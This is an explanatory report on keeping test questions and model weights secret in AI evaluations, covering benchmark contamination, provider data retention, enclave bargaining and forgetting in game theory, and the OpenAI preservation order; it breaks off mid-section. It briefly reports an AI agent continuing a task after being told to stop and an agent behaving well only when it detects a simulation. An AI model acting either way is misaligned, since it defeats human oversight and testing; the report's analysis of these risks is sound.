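# Credible forgetting in confidential AI evaluation

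## The confidentiality problem in testing AI models, and where a system keeps what it sees

Confidential AI evaluation is the testing of an AI model when the model, the test or both are secret. It usually involves two organisations, a *model owner* and an *evaluator*. The model owner holds the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. The evaluator is an outside party, such as a government institute or a research group, that supplies the test questions and wants the result. Even if both want the test, they may not agree on how to run it, because each would have to show the other something it would rather keep secret.

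The evaluator's main worry is *benchmark contamination*. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to test many models, and a model that has seen those questions in its training data can score well by recall. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare this to a student who has glimpsed the exam paper. Some questions are also sensitive, such as those a government body writes about cyberattacks. The model's owner worries about theft of the weights, which represent an enormous investment and which a thief could run without the owner's safeguards.

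The simplest way to test a commercial model is through its API, the interface by which outside software sends requests to a model on the owner's computers. The owner then receives the questions in plain text, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals*. The alternative is to run the model on the evaluator's machines, which requires the owner to hand over the weights. This is not a problem if the company has already published them. Otherwise, few evaluators get them, and those who do tend to have close ties to the company. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, know of no outside evaluator who has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark. In 2026 they piloted a remedy, the *double-blind evaluation*, in which the evaluator never sees the weights and the model owner never sees the questions.

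Showing someone a secret would do little harm if they could be relied on to forget it. *Credible forgetting* means not retaining information one has seen, and giving others good reason to believe this. In a model test, the model's owner would have to forget the questions. The evaluator would have to forget the weights and any internal documents it read to judge the model. The *host*, whoever runs the computers used for the evaluation, would have to forget all of this. The host may be a cloud company, but in an ordinary API test it is often the owner itself. Making the forgetting credible is harder than forgetting, because outsiders cannot tell whether an organisation copied a file before deleting it.

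### Where one question goes

Suppose an evaluator sends a secret question to a hosted language model. The software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts them in the *context* with any instructions and earlier messages. The context is the text that the model receives for one run and can use only during that run. The model computes its answer from the context one token at a time, and it keeps nothing from the run afterward. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in its programming tool's documentation that this is why the tool must send the whole conversation again at every turn. During the run, though, the question is on the host's machines, and a host can in principle read whatever its machines process.

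A first copy may outlast the run because keeping it saves time. For each token in the context, the model calculates intermediate results, known as keys and values, which it uses when it processes later tokens. Providers save these in a *key-value cache* to avoid recalculating them for every request that opens with the same text. OpenAI says its cache stores these numbers and not the tokens themselves. This gives some protection against a casual reader, but the numbers are derived from the question, and caches can leak. The caches last from minutes to a day. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its own cloud, clears the basic version within an hour of last use and keeps an extended version, on storage attached to the processors, for up to 24 hours.

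The provider may also write the question and the answer to a *log*, mainly to look for misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one works, show up only when software compares many requests. By default, none of the company's staff can read these logs, but a small set of approved reviewers can open conversations that automated systems have flagged, and each access goes into a tamper-proof record. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a similar arrangement for its Gemini models, in which authorised employees assess flagged material.

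According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company keeps flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, and the scores its classifiers gave them for up to seven. This matters for safety tests in particular, because a good test of dangerous capabilities looks a lot like misuse. The questions in the 2026 pilot covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, among other things. Such questions, if sent through an ordinary API, are more likely than everyday traffic to be stored the longest and read by a person.

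Whether further copies exist depends on which features the evaluator uses. Uploaded files, saved conversations and batches of requests all need storage to work. OpenAI also has an interface for running evaluations and, according to its data controls page, keeps what it stores there until someone deletes it. *Stored agent memory* can hold copies too. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, and its memory is a separate module that saves material from one run and inserts it into the context of a later one. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* treats the module as an addition that an operator can switch off, encrypt or empty, since the model itself has no record of past conversations. An agent that calls an outside tool may also pass the question to another company with its own rules.

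The table gives typical lifetimes from the providers' documentation as of late 2026. It also draws on Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *Prompt caching*.

| Where a copy may remain | Usual lifetime | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Context, in working memory | One run | Whoever controls the host's machines |
| Key-value cache | Anthropic: five minutes or one hour; OpenAI: up to 24 hours | The host's systems, as numbers |
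| Misuse logs | OpenAI: up to 30 days; Anthropic: up to 30 days; Google: 55 days | Automated systems; authorised staff at Anthropic and Google if flagged |
| Flagged conversations | Anthropic: up to two years | Approved reviewers |
| Saved conversations and files | OpenAI: until someone deletes them | The customer; the provider, within its own rules |
| Batches of requests | Anthropic: 29 days | The customer; the provider, within its own rules |
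| Agent memory | Until its operator empties it | The operator, and any later run that retrieves it |
| Outside tools | Set by the other company | The other company |

Some customers can shorten the list by obtaining *zero data retention*, a provider's contractual promise not to store their inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires the company to report. Unless a customer has a special arrangement, Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, which evaluators most want to test.

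### From a log to the weights

The weights are not in the table because answering a question does not change them. During a run, the processor combines the numbers that represent the context with the weights, layer after layer, to compute a probability for each possible next token. It reads the weights but writes nothing back to them, so the weight file stays the same however many times the model answers a secret question. The weights change during training, when software compares the model's predictions with a given text, works out how a small change in each weight would have reduced the error, makes those changes and saves the result.

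A question can still get into the weights later if someone includes the log in a training set. After that, deleting the log doesn't remove the question's influence on the model. The large providers rule out such training in their terms, with some exceptions for customer consent. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, Anthropic requires the customer's express permission, and Google does not train on its misuse logs. Trask and colleagues accept that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept test questions confidential, but they are concerned that private questions could accidentally end up in a later training run.

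A developer with access to test questions can also use them indirectly, to decide which kinds of training data to include more of or to generate artificial examples that resemble them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) mentions both methods. In either case, a search of the training data for the original wording would find nothing.

### What leaked questions do to scores

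Researchers had signs of widespread leakage by 2024. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 31 openly available models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. It compared how well each model predicted the exact wording of the problems and solutions with how well it predicted paraphrased versions. A model that does much better on the original wording was probably trained on it. About half of the models showed signs of such training. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly continued the text at every point sampled in 223 GSM8K and 67 MATH training examples, and in 25 problems from the MATH test set.

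Most of that evidence concerns a benchmark's practice problems, which developers may legitimately use, and much less of it concerns the test problems. The method also can't always distinguish a model that has seen both sets from one that has seen neither, because it looks for a difference between the two sets.

Newer and much stronger models have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the reference solution or specific wording from the description. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and called for more privately written tests. The tasks were on the public web, so no one had to leak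 them. But a private test is an improvement only while it stays private, which brings back the problem with the API.

Singh and colleagues come closest to measuring that problem. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A company that serves its model through its own API can collect every question the site sends to that model. Providers whose models run on someone else's computers often get only public data, or a fifth of the data on their own models if they ask for it. They estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with published weights had together received 29.7%. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% were asked again word for word the next month.

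To see how much such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a model with 7 billion weights, identical except for the share of Arena data in the final stage of training. They compared each version's answers to 500 hard questions from the site with those of another model of similar size, using a separate model as judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on Arena questions | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
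|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge did not improve. The experiment shows what a company could gain by training on the questions that pass through its API. Singh and colleagues think companies probably do this, but they do not demonstrate it. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. Their best-known finding, that Meta tested 27 private variants before one release, is mainly about picking the best of many scores, which is a separate way to inflate a ranking.

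*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) examines how much leakage it takes to raise a model's test scores. The researchers trained small models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million weights, and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems into the training data. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved hardly more problems than uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped to the maximum. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, so the models had memorised solutions rather than learned any mathematics.

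A finer measure picks up much smaller doses. The test loss, written *L*, is lower the better a model predicts the text of the reference solutions. For each number of copies *R*, the researchers fitted a curve showing how the loss falls as the computing power *C* spent on training grows:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

As *C* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving *E(R)*, the irreducible error, which no amount of computing power would remove if the curve held for ever. *E(R)* was 3.594 without contamination and 0.0347 with 316 copies. Almost every model trained on even a single copy had a loss below 3.594, the limit the curve predicts for training on clean data with unlimited computing power.

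Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Training longer on fresh text reduced this gain, especially in the larger models tested. Leading models are thousands of times bigger than these and train on far more text. Size and extra text have opposite effects, so the experiment doesn't show how many copies would distort a leading model's score.

The MATH example probably overstates the harm from a logged question in one respect, because those copies included worked solutions. Xu and colleagues distinguish a leak of the input alone from a leak of the input with the correct output. An API log normally holds only the question and the model's answer, right or wrong. It also holds the reference solution if the evaluator sends that to a hosted model for grading. But an evaluator who repeats the test on every new version of a model leaves another copy each time.

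None of these studies documents a company training on test questions from its own request logs. An outsider would have great difficulty detecting this, since the logs and the training data are both on the company's machines. Five views of credible forgetting differ over what an evaluator should rely on to believe that a copy is gone. The evaluator could rely on the company's signed promise not to retain anything, on the design of a model that has no memory beyond its context, or on a chip maker whose hardware locks the host out. A fourth option is *unlearning*, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training. The fifth is cryptography, which prevents the other side from ever holding a readable copy.

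## Why an inspector that can forget is worth having

An *inspector* is the person, program or AI model that sees a secret to judge it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the trouble with inspectors in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), a paper on how well markets supply new knowledge. A buyer does not know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has "in effect acquired it without cost". Economists now call this Arrow's disclosure paradox.

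If the seller had enforceable rights over every use of the information, the buyer could look first and pay afterward. Arrow doubted that any law could provide such rights, because using information tends to reveal it and employees take what they know to other firms. Without them, a buyer might offer the average price that similar information has been worth. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes the result. Sellers whose information is worth more than the average drop out, which lowers the average, so buyers offer less and more sellers leave, until only worthless information remains on sale.

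Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's paradox and markets for nonproprietary information*, considers the paradox less severe because a buyer can know in advance whether information is relevant. In this view, the real doubt is whether the seller has the information and will disclose it reliably. This fits AI evaluation, where the evaluator already knows that a model's answers to its questions would be useful. But it can't rely on the owner to report those answers accurately, so someone still has to inspect the model.

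In a confidential evaluation, both sides face the paradox, the owner with its weights and the evaluator with its questions.

### What a secret earns if the buyer can forget it

In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) work out what credible forgetting would be worth to a seller. In their model, an inventor has a secret worth ω, a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. If she develops it alone, she gets only a fraction α₀ of that value. A buyer could realise the full value, but he won't invest without seeing the secret. She can show him all of it or only a part, worth *d*.

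If the buyer pays a price *P* for what he has seen, the payoffs are:

Seller: P + α₀(ω − d)  Buyer: d − P

If he uses it without paying, they are:

Seller: α₀(ω − d)  Buyer: d

Whatever the price *P*, the buyer gains *P* by not paying. The seller foresees this and shows him nothing, so she is left with α₀ω and he gets zero.

If a secret is worth 0.6 and α₀ is 0.4, the seller earns 0.24 by keeping it. If she shows the buyer half and he takes it, she is left with 0.12, or with nothing if she shows him all of it. The secret would be worth 0.6 to him, so 0.36 is lost if they don't trade.

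Stephenson and colleagues propose that the two sides bargain through programs, which they call agents, inside an *enclave*, a hardware-isolated computing environment that the host cannot read or alter. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Both sides choose whether to use the enclave. If either refuses, they are back where they started.
2. The buyer gives his agent a budget, which is the most it may pay. The seller gives her agent the secret.
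3. Inside the enclave, the seller's agent shows the secret to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain over a price.
4. Each agent either accepts the deal or exits.
5. If both accept, the enclave releases the secret to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either exits, or an agreed time runs out, the enclave deletes the session.

The buyer's agent has now seen everything, but the buyer gets the secret only if he pays. Since he can no longer take it for free, the price depends on ordinary bargaining. The researchers use a standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, under which each side receives what it would have had without a deal plus half of the gain from making one. The seller would have had α₀ω, and the gain is ω − α₀ω, so for a fully disclosed secret:

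P = α₀ω + ½(ω − α₀ω) = ω · (1 + α₀)/2

In the example, the seller's share is 0.7 and the price is 0.42. The seller would earn 0.24 by keeping the secret, and the buyer gets something worth 0.6, so each gains 0.18 from the sale.

When a sale succeeds, the buyer keeps the secret, and the enclave deletes it only if the deal fails. In an evaluation, the evaluator doesn't need to keep the weights and the owner doesn't need to keep the questions, so deletion is the normal outcome. Deletion therefore matters even more here than in the model of a sale.

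A seller can use cryptography to prove particular facts about a secret without showing it, but the buyer's agent still needs to see the secret because the buyer may not know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues illustrate this with a buyer who wants a forklift. The seller proves that her machine can lift 10,000 pounds on a modest amount of fuel, and after paying, the buyer discovers that he has bought an elephant. Everything she proved was true, but he had not thought to ask whether it needed 40 gallons of water a day. Similarly, the most worrying thing about an AI model may be something no safety evaluator thought to ask about. An inspector that sees the whole model can notice it and ask further questions.

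### How valuable a secret imperfect enclaves can protect

The result so far assumes an enclave that nobody can break into. To allow for imperfect ones, Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among several enclaves run by different companies, so that any *k* of them could reconstruct it together but a smaller group could not. A company that joins in a theft receives a *k*th of the secret's value if the group escapes detection, and pays a penalty *C* if someone catches it. Writing *D* for the probability of detection, theft does not pay as long as:

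(1 − D) · ω/k ≤ D · C

Rearranging gives the most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect:

ω ≤ C · kD/(1 − D)

The formulas in the paper's main text do not match. If *p* is the chance of detecting a single break-in, the printed inequality gives the chance of detecting a group of *k* break-ins as pᵏ, which is the probability of detecting every one. The limit that the researchers derive from it instead uses 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the probability of detecting at least one. The second formula makes more sense because one discovery is enough to expose the theft. Appendix D builds on that formula, and the figures below follow the appendix. Stephenson and colleagues had posted no corrected version by February 2026.

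In the appendix, five companies run enclaves and any three could reconstruct the secret. Each break-in has a 0.5% chance of detection. The researchers also suppose that larger conspiracies are easier to spot, and represent this by raising the exponent from *k* to *k*², so that:

D = 1 − 0.995⁹ ≈ 4.4%

The limit is then 0.138 times the penalty. They assume that a company caught stealing would lose its whole enclave business. With a forecast industry revenue of $15 billion a year, a profit margin of 25% and a discount rate of 10%, the industry is worth $37.5 billion, and each of the five companies has an equal share worth $7.5 billion. The most valuable secret the five can protect is therefore worth about $1 billion.

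Stephenson and colleagues call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result is sensitive to them. If larger conspiracies attract no extra attention, the chance of detection falls to 1.5% and the limit to about $340 million. With the inequality as printed, the limit would be under $3,000. The penalty also deters only companies that have a business to lose, so it would not deter a foreign intelligence service that broke into the enclaves.

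Even the lower of the two limits from the appendix's formula is probably high enough for a set of test questions, but the weights of a leading AI model could well be worth more than $1 billion. In the formal model, a seller whose secret exceeds the limit shows only as much of it as the enclaves can protect, and still does better than by showing nothing. An evaluator could likewise send only some of its questions, but a model owner can't send only some of the weights, because a third of them can't answer any questions. Dividing the secret is also difficult in practice, because an agent has to read the whole secret to judge it. The pieces must therefore be combined somewhere while the agent works, unless its computation can run on the separate pieces.

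### Agents that make mistakes

The bargaining agents may be unreliable too. If a seller's agent fails to mention part of the secret, the seller gets a lower price but keeps the undisclosed part, so she never ends up worse off than if she had not negotiated.

Mistakes by the buyer's agent are more serious. Stephenson and colleagues let it misjudge the right price by a random amount, equally likely to be too high or too low. They set the buyer's budget at the right price for the most valuable secret possible. The seller's agent refuses offers that are too low, and this alone prevents half of the deals. If an offer is too high, the buyer overpays, but never pays more than the budget.

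With the seller's share at 0.6, the buyer still gains on average as long as the agent's errors stay within 0.6 either way. Without the budget, he would start to lose at 0.4. The average price in this case is only 0.3, so the agent can make large errors before the buyer is worse off using it. The limits are lower when the seller's share is larger. At 0.7, as in the example above, they are about 0.36 with the budget and 0.3 without it.

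Stephenson and colleagues conclude that even today's imperfect AI systems would preserve most of the benefit. They may be right about pricing errors, but their conclusion doesn't cover an agent that reveals the secret by accident or because the other side talks it into doing so. In an evaluation, such leaks matter more than pricing errors. They also assume that the size of the errors doesn't depend on how complex the secret is, and acknowledge that their predictions may need revisiting if complex inventions are harder to judge.

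### Forgetting as a move in a game

Schlegel and Sun study forgetting without tying it to a particular device. Game theorists describe what a player knows by grouping situations into *information sets*. Two situations belong to the same set if the player can't tell them apart when choosing what to do. For a card player who can't see an opponent's hand, all the hands the opponent might hold are in one set. Game theory usually assumes *perfect recall*, which means that players never forget what they have seen and done. Two situations therefore stay in separate sets if the player's past experience would distinguish them.

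Schlegel and Sun add an imaginary pill, called X, that merges some of a player's information sets, so he can no longer tell certain situations apart. He remembers taking the pill but can't later recover what he forgot, and the other players see him take it. He can also use it to commit to forgetting something he has not yet seen. An evaluation needs this version because the owner wants the commitment before showing anything.

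In one proposed resolution of Arrow's paradox, a seller knows which of four states the world is in, and a buyer must choose between two actions. One action is better for him in the first state, and the other is better in the second. His choice makes no difference in the remaining two, although a third party might pay to know which of those holds. The buyer pays a deposit through an intermediary and then looks at the information. If he doesn't want it, he gets his money back after taking a pill that makes him forget it.

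A buyer who declines takes the pill and once again cannot tell the four states apart. If the information would have told him which action to take, he would have to guess after declining, so he prefers to pay. If it is useless to him, he declines and forgets it, and the seller can still offer it to the third party. The pill must come before the refund, because otherwise the buyer could have both the money and the information.

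Forgetting can also help when nobody is selling a secret. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to Wei Dai, a shopkeeper offers a product to the same customer on two days. The most he would pay is the same on both days and is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, but the shopkeeper does not know it. If she remembers the first day, she learns something from whether he bought, and he knows that she will. Her best plan is then to charge 0.3 on the first day and, on the second, 0.6 if he bought or 0.3 if he didn't. A customer who would pay 0.5 therefore refuses to buy at 0.3 on the first day to avoid the higher price on the second.

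If she can forget him, he has no reason to hold back. She charges 0.5 on both days.

| Most the customer would pay | Probability | Two-day revenue if she remembers | Two-day revenue if she forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 20% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Above 0.6 | 40% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Average | | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The paper's sum for the shopkeeper who remembers has two weights swapped, so as printed it comes to 0.39. Swapping them back gives 0.45, the figure Schlegel and Sun report.

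The shopkeeper gains by forgetting because she can't otherwise resist using what she has learned, and the customer, knowing this, would hide his preferences. But the customer loses more on average than she gains. His average benefit, the difference between what he would have paid and what he did pay, falls from 0.325 to 0.25, and some customers who would have bought at 0.3 now buy nothing. An inspector's ability to forget encourages others to be open with it, but who benefits from that openness depends on the bargain.

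Another example is closer to an evaluation. Two countries on the brink of war each send a general to inspect the other's weapons. If each country knew the other's real strength, they could negotiate instead of fighting. But neither will show its secret weapons to someone who could use the knowledge to attack. With the pill, the generals could inspect the weapons, settle the dispute, and forget what they had learned before going home.

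### What forgetting costs the one who forgets

Both papers treat forgetting as something an agent can do without harming its own work. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how well agents can act when they forget. It gives several reasons for building such agents. One is Arrow's paradox, for which it cites the enclave proposal. Another is privacy, since people may be more willing to give their medical history to a system that looks for blood donors if it deletes what it knows about everyone it turns down. A third is safety testing, where an agent that can tell a simulation from the real world could behave well only in the simulation. To prevent this, the agent must also forget whether it has been in the simulation before.

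One of their small examples shows how high the cost can be. An agent faces the same choice up to three times, whether to stop or go on, and cannot remember how often it has already chosen. Stopping at the third choice pays 10, never stopping pays 1, and stopping earlier pays nothing. An agent with a memory would count to three and collect 10. The forgetful agent has to go on with the same probability *x* each time, so its expected payoff is:

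x³ + 10x²(1 − x)

The best it can do is to go on about 74% of the time, for a payoff of about 1.8.

Finding the best strategy is much harder in larger problems. The task is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Tewolde and colleagues built 61 test problems, some with millions of possible situations. In one type, an agent searches a network for suitable people and forgets every unsuitable person it has checked. The researchers compare this to a game of Battleship in which the player forgets misses and so may fire at the same empty square again.

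A commercial solver that looks for the guaranteed best strategy finished only 17 of the 61 problems. Methods that accept a strategy once no small adjustment would improve it did far better. Regret matching+ found such a strategy on 55 problems, and AMSGrad on 60. Regret matching+ matched or beat the payoff of every other method on 43 problems, and AMSGrad did so on 37. But such methods can miss much better strategies, and the researchers constructed a case in which all of their methods do arbitrarily badly.

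An inspector that reads a secret once, reports and shuts down avoids most of this disadvantage, because it has no later decisions to make. The disadvantage would be greater in a long investigation of a model, where the inspector might need what it found on Monday to decide what to look for on Tuesday.

### What the models assume

In Schlegel and Sun's game, everyone can see the buyer take the pill, and their solution to Arrow's paradox depends on this rule. If the seller could not tell whether he had taken it, she would have to assume he might be pretending, and she would go back to showing him nothing. Deleting a file is not visible in this way. Schlegel and Sun accept that a program could keep a hidden copy, and they rely on enclaves to prevent it.

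The pill also works completely. Once it has merged two situations, nothing remains that could separate them again, whereas a real question sent to a hosted model may remain in a cache or log after the model has forgotten it. Stephenson and colleagues consider break-ins when they calculate the limit on a secret's value, but otherwise assume a secure enclave and list hardware attacks as a limitation. They also assume that an agent can judge an invention well enough for its owner to act on the verdict.

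Some of the people behind these models have a commercial interest in the results. The employers listed on the NDAI paper include Pantera Capital, which invests in cryptocurrency and blockchain companies, and Flashbots, which develops blockchain systems that use enclaves. Sun worked on both papers, so the second is not independent support for the first. The algebra is easy to check, but the $1 billion estimate and the confidence in present-day agents rest more on the authors' judgment.

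The comparison between 0.42 and 0.24 makes the enclave look as useful as possible, because the buyer in the model can steal the secret without consequences. There is only one sale, so he has no reputation to protect, and no court will punish him. If he expected stealing to cost him more in damages than the price, he would pay the price instead. In the example, a contract that made him expect to pay more than 0.42 in damages would therefore protect the seller as well as a perfect enclave. Stephenson and colleagues doubt that contracts often achieve this, because the injured party has to discover the misuse, prove it and pay for a lawsuit.

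## The view that a promise not to retain is enough

A company that signs a confidentiality contract may remember an evaluator's questions, but it expects to lose more than it would gain by using them. If an evaluator had a one in twenty chance of discovering a breach and proving it in court, the damages would have to exceed twenty times the company's gain to deter one.

Few evaluators could win damages on that scale over a set of test questions, so the case for contracts rests largely on reputation. A company that cheats on one private test gains a better score on that test, but it breaks much the same promise that it sells to banks, hospitals and law firms, who would all have reason to worry if they found out. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes talks on data retention with a quarter of the 100 largest American companies and with every US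 bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Customers like these can put more pressure on a laboratory than a small evaluator ever could by itself.

Contracts also need no extra computation during a test, and they work with a model of any size, whereas Google ran its double-blind pilot on a Flash Lite model, one of its lighter models. A non-disclosure agreement can cover people as well as machines, so an evaluator who has signed one can read internal documents, question the engineers and change the plan halfway through. Even Isaac and colleagues, who introduce the technical alternative, accept that contracts and zero-logging rules have long worked. But they are vouching for their own employer, Google, and offer no records that an outsider could check.

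### What zero retention leaves out

Zero data retention is the strongest promise the large providers offer as a standard product. Anthropic applies it only to lasting storage after it has returned the answer, and enables it separately for each organisation. OpenAI excludes approved customers' content from its misuse logs and overrides any request to save a response.

Google Cloud customers have to configure zero retention themselves, using the settings listed in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google may log prompts that suggest misuse from customers on its standard online terms, but by default it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement.

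| What remains under zero retention | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value cache | Encrypted, on storage attached to the processors, up to 24 hours | In memory only, until it expires | In memory and in lasting storage, up to 24 hours, unless the customer turns it off |
| Flagged content | Images that may show child sexual abuse | Inputs and outputs, up to two years | Prompts, up to 90 days, unless the customer has a master agreement |
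| Features that still store data | Files, batches, saved conversations, the evaluation tool | Files, batches, code execution, hosted agents | Search results from Google (three days), Google Maps (30 days) |
| Most capable models | Eligible, but OpenAI can withdraw this for a particular customer | 30 days' retention, with temporary exceptions | 30-day logs for a version of Gemini 4 Argon, kept in the customer's environment |

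An evaluator can unknowingly use a feature that the promise doesn't cover. Batch processing is a natural way to put thousands of questions to a model, but neither OpenAI's promise nor Anthropic's covers it. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its software to block excluded features. The request usually goes through, and the company stores the data as it would for a customer without the promise.

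The exception for flagged content is harder to avoid, because tests of dangerous capabilities look like misuse. Anthropic may keep flagged questions even if the evaluator has zero retention, so the promise is weakest for some of the questions where confidentiality matters most. OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, after written notice, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Its staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag. An evaluator that has read the terms closely could negotiate its way out of both exceptions before a test.

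Buying a model through another company's cloud doesn't necessarily prevent retention. Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for the most capable Anthropic and OpenAI models for up to 30 days, unless the developer approves an exemption. For Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the customer must also agree to share this data with Anthropic.

### Why the laboratories want a record

Anthropic withdrew zero retention from its most capable models on 9 June 2026 so that its software could compare requests over time. It wants to catch repeated variations of a forbidden request, as well as espionage and data extortion campaigns. An attacker can split such a campaign into steps that each look like ordinary programming, and a classifier that discards each request immediately after checking it can't compare one step with the next. The company also says that criminals have used credentials stolen from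 its business customers. The best sign of this is a change in an account's usual traffic, which no one can detect without a record of past traffic.

OpenAI describes the same problem, and adds that an AI agent may drift from its instructions over a long task, for example by continuing after someone has told it to stop. But in August 2026 it promised to keep offering zero retention for its leading models. It previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, in which the record of past requests stays on the customer's storage, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Automated software searches the record for patterns and reports to OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. Anthropic followed with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also lets customers hold the record and sends the alerts to their own staff.

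Neither system forgets in the strict sense, since a full record of the requests still exists. This trade-off suits an evaluator, which has its own questions anyway. The weak point is the provider's software, which has to read the questions to look for misuse. Unless the logs are encrypted so that only an enclave can read them, the evaluator has only the provider's word that the software passes on nothing else.

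The terms have also been changing quickly. While Anthropic prepares the new system, it is letting eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention after all. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this option to customers' "own internal business applications", which may not include outside safety tests, and allows Anthropic to withdraw it. An evaluator who tests every new version of a model can't assume that last year's terms will apply to the next version.

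### The court order that stopped OpenAI deleting

A company may also be unable to keep its promise. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting brought similar cases. They claimed in part that people used ChatGPT to read articles without paying, so they wanted its conversation logs as evidence. OpenAI's policy was to purge conversations within 30 days after a user deleted them, and API logs after 30 days.

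In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether it could set aside the deleted conversations or make them anonymous, and by May she still had no clear answer. On 13 May, her *Order* (2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

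Three days later, in her second *Order* (Wang, 2025), she explained her worry that someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might hear of the lawsuit and delete the evidence. OpenAI (2025) objected that nobody had shown that users did this, and that the tens of billions of conversations it already kept were enough for a representative sample. It argued that, on the newspapers' own figures, at least 99.994% of the extra data would be irrelevant to their claims.

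Judge Wang's reasoning fitted the API especially poorly, because API customers can't choose individual logs to delete and so couldn't hide anything selectively. Wang nevertheless kept API data within the order. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they were infringing copyright.

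The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API accounts. It did not cover the Enterprise or university versions of ChatGPT, or API customers with zero retention. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the company had stored nothing from those API customers, so there was nothing to preserve.

The two sides agreed in October to end the arrangement. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI could resume normal deletion from 26 September, except for accounts linked to a list of web domains that the newspapers had identified. It had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI said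 that only a small legal and security team could open this data, and that it would not give the data to the newspapers at that time. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* describes a later dispute in the same litigation, in which OpenAI resisted an order to turn over 20 million conversations with the identifying details removed.

An American evaluator who sent secret questions through an ordinary API account that summer would have expected OpenAI to delete them within 30 days. Instead, they went into a legal archive with no fixed deletion date. This did not break OpenAI's promise, because its terms made an exception for data that the law required it to keep. The company also fought the order for months, which supports the view that it takes such promises seriously, although it had its own reasons not to give the newspapers more evidence. The order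 did not affect zero retention, so a promise never to store a question protected the question better than a promise to delete it later. The dispute did not settle whether a court could make a company start recording data it had never stored.

The case also gives some idea of how hard it is for an outsider to find out what a company has deleted. The newspapers accused OpenAI of destroying large batches of conversations in response to the lawsuit, and OpenAI denied this in a sworn declaration. By then OpenAI had produced more than 110,000 documents, with a judge supervising the exchange. An evaluator would usually worry instead that the company had kept too much, and would have only its contractual rights to help it investigate.

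### FrontierMath and the agreement not to train

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original and very difficult mathematics problems. It kept most of the problems private to prevent contamination. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of the benchmark. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch AI revised its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

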